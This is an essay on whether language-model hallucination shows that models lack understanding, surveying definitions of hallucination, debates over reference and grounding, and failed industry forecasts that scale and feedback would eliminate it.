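# Hallucination as evidence on whether language models understand

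## The dispute over understanding and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of their answers are false. When a model presents a falsehood as fact, without any sign of doubt, researchers call it a hallucination. Hallucinations have persisted through several generations of models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that even the most advanced models still hallucinate on short factual questions when they have no search engine or other outside tool.

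Some philosophers and linguists think hallucination was to be expected because language models do not understand the words they produce. Alvarado, for example, argues in *What Large Language Models Know* that hallucination is a by-product of an approach to meaning that leaves out the link between words and things. Others expected more data, larger models and better training to eliminate the problem. Writers on the subject use both "understanding" and "hallucination" loosely, so judging which side the evidence favours requires defining both terms first.

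### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the layers of the network adjust those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so "bat" may lose its association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The network then returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might have the highest probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this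 until the answer is complete.

The software can always pick the most probable next token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. With random draws, the same question can yield different answers on different runs. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore separates the distribution a model has learned from any single sample drawn from it. No step in generating a sentence compares it with the world, unless the product around the model adds a search or some other tool.

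Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Formally, they minimise the average of −log P over the tokens in the text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, then on human judgements about which answers are better. Lin points out that this second stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. A finding about hallucination in base models therefore need not hold for the assistants that people use.

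Everyone in the dispute can accept this, but they disagree about what follows from it. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, in which selection for survival and reproduction gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison answers the quick argument that models cannot understand because they were trained to predict tokens, but it gives no reason to think that they do understand.

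### Deflationism and inflationism

The names for the two sides come from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). Inflationism holds that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are correct, and deflationism holds that none are. A single correct attribution is enough to make inflationism true, so it would be true if a model knew that Paris is the capital of France, even if the model felt nothing.

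Few authors defend either view for every mental capacity. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that language models lack semantic understanding, and Søgaard argued in 2023 that they can have it; both arguments concern only that capacity. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes a deflationist view of meaning, arguing that models lack the right kind of intentions, but grants that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. Grzankowski and colleagues name Cappelen and Dever as the exception because their book defends AI cognition in general, though even they stay neutral on consciousness. The argument over hallucination is about understanding.

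Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think this dispute is about more than a word. They imagine a doctor who receives an unusual diagnosis from a model with a 95% score on a medical benchmark. She cannot tell from the score whether to trust this diagnosis. She needs to know whether the output tracks how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or only echoes medical phrasing, and Queloz and Beckmann hold that this amounts to asking whether the model understands. A deflationist (a term they use more narrowly, for people who want to describe models in purely statistical or mathematical terms) can reply that "pattern-matching that tracks structure" serves the same purpose without the mental vocabulary. That may be so, but then the two sides share a question about how the model works, and evidence can bear on it.

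### Five things "understanding" may mean

Understanding has no agreed definition. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat it as a relation between a system and a target, and show how two people can accept the same facts and still disagree. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past observations in a table, and scores 83% on a test. Another calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and scores 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with performance will favour the first program, while anyone who equates it with internal structure will favour the second.

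Hallucination can cause the same confusion, because a false answer might be evidence of several different failures, five of which come up in this dispute.

*Competent use of words* is the ability to combine words grammatically and aptly. For example, the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner review a large body of evidence that modern models are sensitive to such structure. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) defends this structural competence as one of several real kinds of understanding. Hallucinations seldom count against it, because a false sentence about someone's birthday is usually still good English.

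*Reference* is the relation by which a word stands for a particular thing in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, whose only substantive belief about the mathematician Peano is the false one that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. They argue that Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because of the history connecting the community's use of the name to the man. If they are right, a speaker can refer to something even when nearly all of the speaker's beliefs about it are false.

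*Factual knowledge* here means having the correct information in a form that can produce correct answers. Philosophers usually also require belief, but whether models have beliefs is disputed, so this weaker definition is more useful for interpreting experiments.

*Awareness of one's own ignorance* is the ability to tell what one knows from what one does not. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and little from better awareness of the limits of those facts. People can also have knowledge without this awareness, or the reverse. One student may know very little but always admit it, while another may know a great deal but bluff about the rest.

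A speaker *aims at truth* if the truth or falsity of a statement affects whether they assert it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this idea to distinguish liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) argues that models are even further from aiming at truth than bullshitters are, because a bullshitter could choose to speak truthfully, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

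Understanding can also be divided according to how a network organises information internally. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this approach to distinguish a grasp of concepts, of contingent and changing facts, and of the principles that connect facts. Some philosophers also make conscious experience a condition of understanding. Hallucination is weak evidence on whether a model meets that condition, since conscious people also make things up.

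### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, meaning that it is worded without a hedge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whatever may be happening inside the network. Declining to answer or saying "I don't know" (abstention) is therefore never a hallucination.

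*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a model can make. Many mistakes fall outside this definition because they assert nothing false, such as the misspelled greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?"

According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, still gave the standard meaning as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". When outputs are judged against a source document, a true answer can count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B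 Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would mark it as true. Liu and colleagues recommend that every test state which source determines what is true and which takes precedence when sources conflict. For the dispute over understanding, the world is the natural choice, since the deflationist's complaint concerns how a model's words relate to the world.

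A liar believes a statement is false and wants the hearer to believe it. Readers cannot tell from the text of an answer whether a model meets these conditions. Some hallucinations concern points that the same model gets right when asked in another way, but that alone does not show an intent to deceive. Fiction writers do not claim to report facts, so an invented street in a detective story misleads nobody. The same street in reply to a request for directions is a hallucination. Classifying a sentence therefore requires knowing the request as well as the reply.

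### Four cases

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. All three answers are hallucinations, and the case is clearer than most because, under that instruction, giving a bare date amounts to claiming to know it. The different answers also suggest that the model had not simply stored one wrong date.

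*An invented court case.* Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recounts how a lawyer used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a legal brief and received citations to cases that did not exist. A citation implies that the cited case exists, so this too is a false statement presented as fact. Unlike the model's answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, which misdescribed a real person, the name of an invented case refers to nothing.

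Suppose the model had hedged its wrong guess by replying, "I'm not sure, but it may be 15 June." Under the definition, this is not a hallucination. Yona and colleagues regard such an answer as a hypothesis for the user to consider. A model could then avoid hallucinating, in this sense, by hedging everything, but they concede that uniform hedging carries no information about which answers to doubt.

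Many researchers would count the hedged guess anyway, because they count every error. Kim and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four said their own work had done so. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 25 flatly wrong and another 10 wrong with a hedge, it has produced 35 hallucinations if every error counts, and 25 if only confident errors do.

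Models sometimes repeat falsehoods from their training data. Mácha cites research which found that the myth that humans use 10% of their brains appears in large text collections far more often than the correction. A model that repeats the myth without warning the reader is hallucinating, since the statement is false. But Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt, so a faithful copy of a myth would not count as one. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander et al., 2025) separates these errors from those where the data contained the correct fact and those where it contained neither the fact nor the falsehood. This separation is sensible, because a person who repeats a myth from a schoolbook has a bad source but may understand every word of it.

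### Why many authors prefer "confabulation"

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. The metaphor fits poorly because a model that only processes text perceives nothing, and Mácha adds that it suggests a system that knows the truth but misperceived it. Confabulation is a closer metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) describes it as producing false memories that fill gaps, with no intention to deceive, most often in people with severe memory impairment. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for changing the metaphor, and Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" alike.

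"Hallucination" and "confabulation" are more useful if they mean different things. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in the speaker's information. The birthday and the court case probably qualify, but the myth about the brain does not, because the model had a false claim to copy and so had no gap to fill.

Authors draw this line in different places, however. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that persist under every rewording and sampling setting they try. By their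 test, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model answers correctly on some runs and so must contain the information.

Repeated failure on that test cannot prove that a model lacks the information, since the next rewording might succeed, so Kim and colleagues treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound on missing knowledge. A few of the successes may also have been lucky guesses. Among the questions that a model got right only after rewording, the median share of rewordings that produced a correct answer was 17% for one model and 13% for another.

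## The argument that models without reference must hallucinate

A model that invents a birthday or a court case may simply be short of a fact. Some deflationists think the trouble goes deeper. On their view a model's words never had any connection with people or courts, so the model was not reporting on them even when it got them right. Hallucination then belongs to the design, and better training will not remove it. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

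1. A language model learns only relations among words.
2. Relations among words do not settle what the words refer to, or which sentences are true.
3. Truth cannot guide a system that does not represent it.
4. False output is therefore built into language models, and their true output is luck.

### The case for each step

Alvarado bases the claim that models learn only relations among words on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar surroundings have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris gave it a scientific form in 1954. To apply it, a program records which words appear within, say, two places of each other in a large body of text. It then compresses these records into a list of numbers, or vector, for each word, so that words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. In one set of vectors from Stanford, the nearest neighbours of "queen"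 include "princess", "Elizabeth" and "coronation". The vectors make a good thesaurus, but nothing in them connects the word "queen" with an actual queen. Current models also adjust each vector to the surrounding text, but Alvarado replies that this only adds more relations among words.

The best-known argument that such relations cannot settle reference comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that speakers can use e to convey. Understanding means getting from e to i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Training text contains no intents, however many expressions it supplies, so they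 conclude that a model trained on form alone cannot learn M.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without ever seeing the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts impersonating one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what "sticks" refers to.

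In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha agrees that hallucination follows from the design of the models, but he blames a lack of propositions rather than a lack of reference. A proposition is roughly what a whole sentence states. Only propositions can be true or false, so a single word such as "Paris" is neither. Mácha argues that models represent words but have no separate units for propositions, so nothing inside them can be true or false. He cites an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues edited a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it answered "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia, which would not happen in a system that stored each fact separately. Mácha thinks representing truth is necessary to end hallucination but not sufficient, since a system would also need a reliable supply of true propositions.

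Alvarado writes that even a language model's true sentences are true by accident, because the system has none of the means people use to look for truth or check it. Bender reaches a similar conclusion. She told O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, that the problem of hallucination "isn't fixable". In her view, language models only make things up, and when a reader finds the result correct, that is by chance.

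### A formal version

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, turns the argument into a proof. Let R(x) be the state of the world that a sentence x describes, and let V₀ be a function that gives 1 to every state that actually obtains and 0 to every other state. A sentence is true if V₀(R(x)) = 1. A model with training text C and prompt P returns

ŷ = argmaxₓ f(x | C, P),

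the sentence x with the highest probability f, given C and P. The function V₀ appears nowhere in this formula. Now take two possible worlds that contain the same training text and the same prompt, and suppose that R(ŷ) obtains in one and not in the other. The model returns ŷ in both, so in one of them its answer is false. Bouyamourn's example is the American presidential election of 2020. Joe Biden won it, but with some training text and some prompt the most probable sentence could be that Donald Trump did.

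A second theorem covers training text that contains only true sentences. Models can produce sentences that nobody has written before, and for any such sentence there is a possible world in which everything in the training text is true and the new sentence is false. The new sentence may closely resemble the old ones, but resemblance, unlike synonymy, does not preserve truth.

The proof holds the training text fixed while the world changes, but in practice they change together. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers would have reported it, and a model trained on those newspapers would have learned a different sentence. The theorem also applies to people. A historian who has read a certain set of documents will write the same sentence whether or not the documents are misleading on that point. The proof shows that a system that learns from evidence can be wrong. Bouyamourn claims little more than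 this, saying that hallucination is always possible but that models do not always hallucinate.

His remedy counts more against the argument from reference than for it. A model has evidential closure if everything it prints is either in a body of evidence or synonymous with something in it. To achieve this, a program generates a candidate answer, compares it with the evidence and prints "I don't know" if it finds no match. The evidence can be sensor readings, but it can also be an online encyclopedia, because its writers have already observed the world and described it. The language model inside such a system has no more contact with the world than before, but if the encyclopedia is right and the matching works, the system stops hallucinating, though it can't answer questions about subjects the encyclopedia omits.

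### Can words learned from text refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen think the opening steps of the argument are wrong to treat training text as bare form. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about Peano, but the same words in a text message from Luke, the misinformed student, are about him because of the name's history in Luke's community. The words in a model's training data come from the same community and have the same history. On this view, known as externalism, reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, so a model's isolation from the world does not by itself prevent its words from referring.

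Ordinary speakers depend on the same mechanism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" still refers to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and has contact with other people only through a text screen. If Izzy learns to write competently about Peano, most people would probably agree that he refers to Peano. But they may agree partly because Izzy is human. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a language community the way Luke does.

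Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but deny that it helps models. They point out that Kripke, one of its founders, required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has the right causal history but does not use it to refer to the emperor. The intention need not be conscious, and a child can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot, because its training concerns only which token follows which, and because it gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about a flying mammal or sports equipment.

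The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network. Later layers adjust that vector to the context, and even Alvarado accepts that this separates the senses of ambiguous words. The same reply weakens another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections, this one to Cappelen and Dever's view that a name in an AI system can denote whatever supplied most of the information associated with it. The objection is that, on this view, a model with one vector for "Muhammad" might refer to a famous boxer even while telling some other Muhammad his credit score. But a model that uses the surrounding text to distinguish different Muhammads has more than one internal state associated with the name.

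The remaining requirement is an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a link between an internal representation and the behaviour it explains. Whether models contain the right kind of representation is partly an empirical question, and nobody can settle it from the training objective alone. The claim that a model's words do not refer is therefore contested, and it is a weak basis for predicting error.

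### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a different argument that language models can refer to things. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised about older AI programs. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but it is just as unclear what connects those vectors to anything outside the system.

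Researchers use "grounding" for a word's link to the thing it stands for, to sights and movements, to other words, to a conversation partner's use of the word, or to a database entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only a link to the thing itself (referential grounding) solves the puzzle of how a model's words can refer to things. A picture of a dog inside the system is another representation, which must itself be connected to dogs. They conclude that images or a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer.

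Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can supply the link between a model and the world. When people rate a model's answers partly for factual accuracy, training strengthens the internal states that lead to accurate answers. Those states then have a function that involves the world, much as the heart's function is to pump blood because evolution favored hearts that did. They suggest that pretraining alone may sometimes have this effect too, though less directly.

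Bender and Koller can accept a good part of this. Their argument concerns systems trained only on form, and they exempt training data that spells out how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also concede that a learner gets partial grounding from a collection of computer programs if the collection includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and the developers equip the learner to interpret those tests. Modern assistants have had a great deal of this sort of training. So the claim that models learn only relations among words fits base models much better than the chatbots whose hallucinations people complain about.

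Mácha calls the attempt to ground words futile as a cure for hallucination because, he says, a model whose every word had the right connection to the world could still combine those words into a false sentence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière had not claimed that grounding would cure hallucination or be evidence of understanding. They expressly leave open whether models understand anything, and they do not credit models with any conception of truth or falsity. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a still more limited claim, that any reference in a model is derived from the human practices that shaped its training text.

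Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains why the two questions are separate. A laboratory may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a calibrated instrument, keep a log and discover any mistake when later measurements disagree. A text-only model may produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to correct it if it doesn't match the facts. Reynolds calls this capacity corrective control, and a system can have reference without it.

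### Reference and error come apart

People often say false things about what they successfully refer to. Kripke mentioned often hearing that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. If "Einstein" meant whoever invented the bomb when those speakers used it, their claim would be true. It is false because they are talking about Einstein, who did not invent it. Similarly, when a model gives the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai, the name may still refer to him even though the date is wrong.

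Competent speakers also use names that refer to nothing. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he reasoned the same way about Mercury, whose orbit also departs slightly from Newtonian predictions, and concluded that there was undiscovered matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. It does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier still understood "Vulcan" as well as he had understood talk of the planet beyond Uranus before anyone saw it. The name of a court case that a model has invented also refers to nothing. Le Verrier had good evidence for his planet and the model had none for its case, but we cannot infer that difference from the fact that neither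 name refers to anything.

A system can produce true output without reference. A database of correct answers returns only true statements, yet nobody supposes that the database itself refers to anything. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from text in two languages without any matched sentences. They say that if such programs became as accurate as other translation programs, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. They also warn against confusing what a speaker intends to convey with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken. Their theory concerns what a model understands and does not predict how often it will hallucinate. The octopus's worst answer in their story, "Cool idea, great job!", is not a false statement of fact.

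Missing reference is also a weak explanation because it never varies. If a model's words do not refer, they fail to refer in its true answers as much as in its false ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, give an example that shows this, although they offer it in support of the deflationary side. A model asked to explain how Galileo's lessons about the heavens influenced Aristotle may invent a plausible story, though Aristotle lived some nineteen centuries earlier. The same model often gives the right dates when asked directly when each man lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute the error to the lack of a human sense of time, which would rule out the story from the start. But the names "Aristotle" and "Galileo" stand in the same relation to the world in both questions. The difference must come from something that changes between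 the questions, such as which information the wording leads the model to use.

### What "luck" means

A model is more likely than a random guesser to be right about common facts, so the claim that its true output is luck is wrong if luck means doing no better than chance. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because people mostly wrote that in its training text, and they mostly wrote it because it is true. Mácha grants that following statistical patterns leads to accurate answers in many cases.

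Alvarado means luck in a different sense, that the model has no justification for its true sentences. This may well be correct, but it bears only on whether a true answer amounts to knowledge and implies nothing about how many answers will be true. Someone who reads aloud from a reliable tide table in a language they do not know has no justification for what they say, yet is right nearly every time.

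The tide table is also a counterexample to the claim that truth cannot guide a system that does not represent it. The table does not represent truth, but its makers checked earlier versions against the sea and corrected them, so truth shaped the table through them. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, a constraint that a system inherits from corrections other people made. Training text is full of such corrections, and post-training adds more. They do not help with events after training ends or with matters that few people have written about. Mácha has a much stronger case there, because a system with no grasp of truth cannot detect when the corrections it inherited do not cover a question.

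Whether models lack such a grasp is a separate question. Mácha cites studies that found patterns of internal activity associated with truth, but he dismisses them because the patterns are spread across the network and overlap with others. For a model to represent a proposition, he requires a separate unit that developers can alter without disturbing the rest. Human memory may not meet that standard. The Namibia experiment shows that the model stored different facts in overlapping form, but it also shows that the model had information about Moscow to disturb.

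### If the outputs mean nothing, they cannot be false

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs have no meaning. Their main examples are ambiguous sentences. In one, Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. When a model produces the same sentence, it has no intention behind it, so there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerns. They extend the argument to unambiguous words because any string of letters could mean something different under other conventions, and a speaker needs some attitude that ties the string to one set of conventions.

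Hallucination is hard to use as evidence that a model's output lacks meaning, because a meaningless string is not false. If the sentence "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" means nothing when a model prints it, the model has not made a false statement about Kalai, and strictly speaking it has not hallucinated. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". Readers supply that interpretation by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote the text, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. The sentence is then false only as the reader interprets it.

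The position is consistent, and researchers could go on measuring hallucination as they do now, since graders already read every answer as ordinary English. But it no longer links meaninglessness to error. True answers are also true only on their most natural interpretation, so the output of a model that never made a mistake would be as meaningless as that of a model that was always wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye even need many of the strings to be true when people read them naturally, because they hold that readers can gain knowledge this way.

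Hattiangadi and Schoubye do appeal to hallucination once as supporting evidence. They contrast Sita, who may choose among several wordings of one belief, with a model that may give a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. But that variation comes from random sampling, and they would hardly say that the outputs acquire meaning when developers turn the randomness off.

One could instead say that a model's sentences have the meanings English gives them. A hallucination is then a false statement in the full sense, like Luke's about Peano. But a false statement about Kalai has to be about Kalai, so anyone who describes a hallucination this way has already accepted that the name refers. Mácha's version of the argument avoids this difficulty, because a sentence can express a false proposition even if nothing inside the system that printed it represents that proposition. His explanation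 withstands these objections better than the other deflationary explanations of hallucination, but whether it is correct depends on what researchers find inside the models.

### A strong and a weak prediction

"Models will always hallucinate" can be a weak prediction, that some hallucinations will remain however good the models become, or a strong one, that hallucination rates cannot fall far unless developers abandon the present design. A large, lasting fall in the rate on questions that models answer without outside help would refute only the strong prediction.

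Most of the deflationary writers commit themselves only to the weak prediction. Bouyamourn's theorem concerns what is possible. Alvarado noted in 2024 that factual errors were already becoming less frequent as developers trained models on human feedback. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a system without understanding might score highly on tests that do not demand perfection. Bender's remark that hallucination is not fixable sounds like the strong prediction, but in the same interview with O'Brien she accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often. She expected the remaining errors to be more obscure and so harder for readers to notice. This separate prediction about where errors will occur is more interesting because it could prove false even if some errors persist.

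Ackermann and Emanuilov come closer to the strong prediction. They argue that additions such as search, or further training, can mask hallucination but never resolve it, and that errors suppressed in one place will return in another form. The danger is that any improvement can then be dismissed as masking. But they also propose benchmarks for errors about time, mood and the practical uses of things, and a steady fall in those errors would count against their argument. One of their reasons, that a model cannot abstain because it must always produce another token, is mistaken as it stands. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more probable.

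The weak prediction is safe, but inflationists accept it too, since people who understand what they are talking about also make mistakes. Mácha's argument needs the stronger premise that models produce falsehoods at a high rate. He draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we can find most of what they say true and consistent. Mácha argues that models fail this test because their falsehoods are so pervasive. If most of a model's statements turn out to be true and consistent, it passes the test, and Davidson's principle no longer gives a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

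## The expectation that scale and training would end hallucination

Bender called hallucination unfixable in 2023, when several leaders of AI companies expected it to disappear soon. Some gave dates, all of which have passed.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and persistent critic of language models, describes one such forecast in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). He recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet him any amount of money that hallucinations "would go away in three months". Marcus says that he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. If Marcus remembers this correctly, Hoffman's forecast was wrong, because language models still hallucinated years later.

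Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, describes the exchange that followed on X. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?", and Marcus said he had already offered $25,000. Marcus later added that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

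Read in its ordinary sense, Suleyman's forecast failed, since Yona and colleagues still found hallucinations in the most advanced models in 2026. If the forecast is allowed a 20% error rate, whether it failed depends on the questions asked, because a model might get nearly every capital city right but most birthdays of minor officials wrong. Crovitz mentions no agreed set of questions, and without one nobody could have settled the bet.

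Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his forecast in Delhi, also in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, had asked him about hallucinations, because a single invented ingredient can ruin a dish. According to O'Brien, Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". People were still discussing hallucinations when the two years ended in June 2025. That month Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that chatbots' inventions were still embarrassing their users, and in September researchers at OpenAI published the paper by Kalai and colleagues on why models hallucinate.

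It is harder to say whether the problem had reached "a much, much better place", because Altman attached no number to it. A question on Metaculus, a public site where people forecast events without staking money, set a specific threshold. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would release, by 30 June 2025, a model that hallucinated five times less than the original GPT-4. It opened on 12 June 2023, so it covered almost the same period as Altman's forecast. When 47 people had taken part, the community forecast stood at 80%, which shows that the optimism had spread beyond company leaders. When 65 people had taken part, it was down to 10%, and the question resolved as No. That result is compatible with a large improvement, since a model that hallucinated half as often as GPT-4 would also have fallen short of the threshold.

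Raza Habib, who had been a research intern at Google before he co-founded the AI company Humanloop, gave a shorter deadline. Royle (2024) reports in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that Habib told a conference in April 2024 he was optimistic about solving the problem. When pressed on how long it would take, he said "Within a year." In April 2025 no company had solved it. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus looked back on 2025 and wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations". Marcus had a reputation as a sceptic to protect, but OpenAI's researchers agreed with him on this point.

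The missed dates are evidence against the forecasters' timing, but weaker evidence about what training can achieve. Axios partly blamed companies that prioritized speed and scale over accuracy. A defender of the forecasts could say that the companies had the means to end hallucination but did not use them. To judge that reply, we need to know why anyone expected those means to work.

### The argument from understanding to elimination

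Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the fullest argument for this expectation shortly before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*, the journalist Craig Smith told him that ChatGPT had identified Smith as a journalist but credited him with awards he never won. Smith thought this happened because language models don't understand the reality behind language.

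Sutskever disagreed. To predict text well, he argued, a model has to understand the process that produced it, including the people who wrote it and the world they were writing about. For example, he said, a model trained only on text represents purple as closer to blue than to red, and red as closer to orange than to purple, although it has never seen a colour. In his view, pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality". He thought they hallucinate because pretraining teaches them about the world but not how to produce good answers. Feedback from human raters would teach them this, and he saw "quite a high chance" that it would "address hallucinations completely".

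In general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that predicts text well enough understands the world that the text describes.
2. A system that understands the world tracks the truth about it, so that its answers depend on the facts.
3. Scale improves the tracking, and feedback teaches the model to assert only what it has tracked.
4. With enough scale and feedback, therefore, hallucination will vanish.

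The colour example supports the claim that text can teach a model something about the world. But many sentences reflect the similarity of purple to blue, while the list of Craig Smith's awards may appear on one web page or none. A model could understand colours, journalism and how prizes work, and still have no way to work out which prizes Smith has won.

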